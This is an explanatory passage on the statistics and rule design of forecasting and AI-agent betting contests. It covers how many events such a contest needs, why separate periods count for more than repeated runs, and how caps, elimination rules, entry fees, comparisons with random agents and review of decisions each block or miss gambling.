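*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, whatever its rules, a contest needs a number of events that grows at least in proportion to log(n)/ε² to reliably pick a forecaster whose accuracy is within ε of the best of n. Halving the acceptable gap, ε, quadruples this minimum. Increasing the number of entrants from 6 to 300 only about triples it.

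A statistical test doesn't solve the problem if there is too little data. Staněk simulated contests like M6 in which every team had the same expected score, then applied a standard test for differences between teams. The test should give a false alarm 5% of the time, and with five teams it did. With 50 teams it gave a false alarm 90% of the time, and with 163 teams, every time. Staněk had to recalibrate the test before applying it to the real contest.

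### Separate periods count for more than repeated runs

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Witkowski and colleagues give the extreme case of a contest in which every event is a copy of the first, so either all of them happen or none do. More events then add no information, and no rule can reliably find the best forecaster.

Rerunning agents over the same football season or month of share prices comes close to this, because the match results or prices don't change between runs.

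Return to the earlier example, in which the luck of the period and the luck of the run each have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Suppose two agents have independent luck and one is truly better by 10 points. With P periods and R runs in each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(2 × (20² + 20²/R)/P).

The evaluator needs 64 periods, with one run of each agent per period, to make the true gap twice the standard error. With 100 runs of each agent per period, 33 periods are enough, but that takes 3,300 runs of each agent instead of 64. With only one period, the standard error never falls below 28 points, however many runs there are.

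If an evaluator compares agents with similar habits over the same dates, the luck they share cancels out, so fewer periods may be enough to rank them by skill. In a simulated business, the evaluator can create a new period by drawing new random events. In a test on historical data, the evaluator can use other years if the agents haven't memorised them. In a live contest, the evaluator has to wait for more time to pass.

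### Limits, fees and checks

Organisers can also restrict gambles directly or check for them afterwards. Each rule in the table still allows some gambles and can hide some skill.

| Rule | What it blocks or exposes | What it misses | Skill it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on leverage or stakes | Borrowed bets and doubling | Long shots | Choosing the right stake |
| Elimination after a large loss | A last bet to recover | Gambles made before the limit | Recovering from a bad start |
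| Cap on the score | Lotteries | Small gains with rare disasters | Results above the cap |
| Entry fee | Large numbers of speculative entries | Gambles by those who enter | Good agents whose developers can't pay |
| Comparison with random agents | Results that luck could explain | Rare disasters that haven't happened | A small edge |
| Review of decisions | Lucky long shots and doubling | Risks the reviewers overlook | Unusual methods that work |

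M6 capped leverage. Staněk describes a rule that each team's long and short positions had to add up to between 25% and 100% of its money, so teams couldn't borrow to enlarge their bets or avoid betting altogether.

A cap on stakes goes further. If an agent can stake at most 5% of its balance, a doubling strategy that starts at 1% has to stop after three losses in a row, because the fourth stake would be about 8%. Even-money bets can't produce a very large win quickly either, since 20 wins in a row multiply the balance by only 2.65. But an agent with a balance of 100 can still stake 5 on a fair long shot that pays 100 times the stake, which leaves it with 595 one time in a hundred and 95 otherwise. To prevent this, the organiser would have to limit the possible payout as well as the stake.

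The same cap prevents a skilled bettor from staking enough on a good bet. On the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, a 5% stake gives less than half the growth of the 20% Kelly stake. The cap also makes an agent that knows the right stake look the same as one that would have staked everything, since both bet the maximum.

Eliminating players after a large loss narrows the spread of results but doesn't end the gambling. Suppose a six-player, winner-take-all contest stops any player who loses half of the starting 100, so each player can gamble with only 50. With fair bets, final balances range from 50 to 350 instead of 0 to 600, but the median is still only 59.

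Elimination can also remove an agent that was about to improve. A rule that ended KellyBench runs after a 30% loss, for example, would have stopped the Claude agent that later won back nearly all its losses. The threat of elimination may encourage risk-taking, as it seemed to do in MemeEconomy.

With a capped score, any balance above the cap counts as the cap. If the cap is 200, the lottery agent's 600 counts as 200, and its mean score falls from 100 to 33. No fair gamble can raise the expected score under a cap, but a fair gamble whose outcomes all stay below the cap doesn't lower it either. The insurer never ends above 120, so its mean score remains 100, the same as an idle agent's.

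A low cap also hides large differences in skill. A Kelly bettor who plays 20 rounds of the 60% bet at least doubles the starting money in about 42% of runs. A cap at double the starting money would give all those runs the same score.

An entry fee can reduce gambling because it keeps the field small, and players in a smaller field take less risk. *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003) finds that a small field and limits on contestants' quality may both help a contest select the better contestants. *Skewing the odds* finds that when the gap in skill is large enough, weak contestants stop gambling and the ranking selects the strong ones perfectly.

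The effect of a fee on gambling depends on when contestants pay it. They pay an entry fee before they play, whereas the submission fee in Whitmeyer's model, which they pay once they know their result, increases gambling. A benchmark that lets developers test an agent privately and publish only good results also encourages gambling, because failed gambles stay hidden. An organiser can avoid this by registering every agent before its first run and publishing all the results, without charging developers a fee.

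Comparing agents' results with those of random agents shows how impressive they are. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) compared the M6 teams with randomly chosen portfolios. Some teams had worse extreme losses than the random portfolios, and random portfolios that mixed long and short positions could match the teams' extreme results. Most of the teams that differed clearly from standard investment benchmarks did worse than those benchmarks.

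The random agents need to take risks similar to those of the agent being tested, as in Ross's simulation of a random trader for Alpha Arena. If they all play like the lottery agent, the steady agent's 110 beats only 83% of them. The steady agent would therefore always fail a test that requires beating 95% of random agents in a single run. The right comparison for the winner of a six-agent contest is the best of six random agents.

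Reviewing an agent's decisions can expose a gamble, such as doubling bets or selling options, before it fails. But reviewers tend to reward methods they recognise. KellyBench's grading guide, for example, gives points for Kelly staking, but GPT-5.4 had the best average return without using it. Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking what each bet could gain or lose and how likely each result was, instead of whether the agent used a particular formula.
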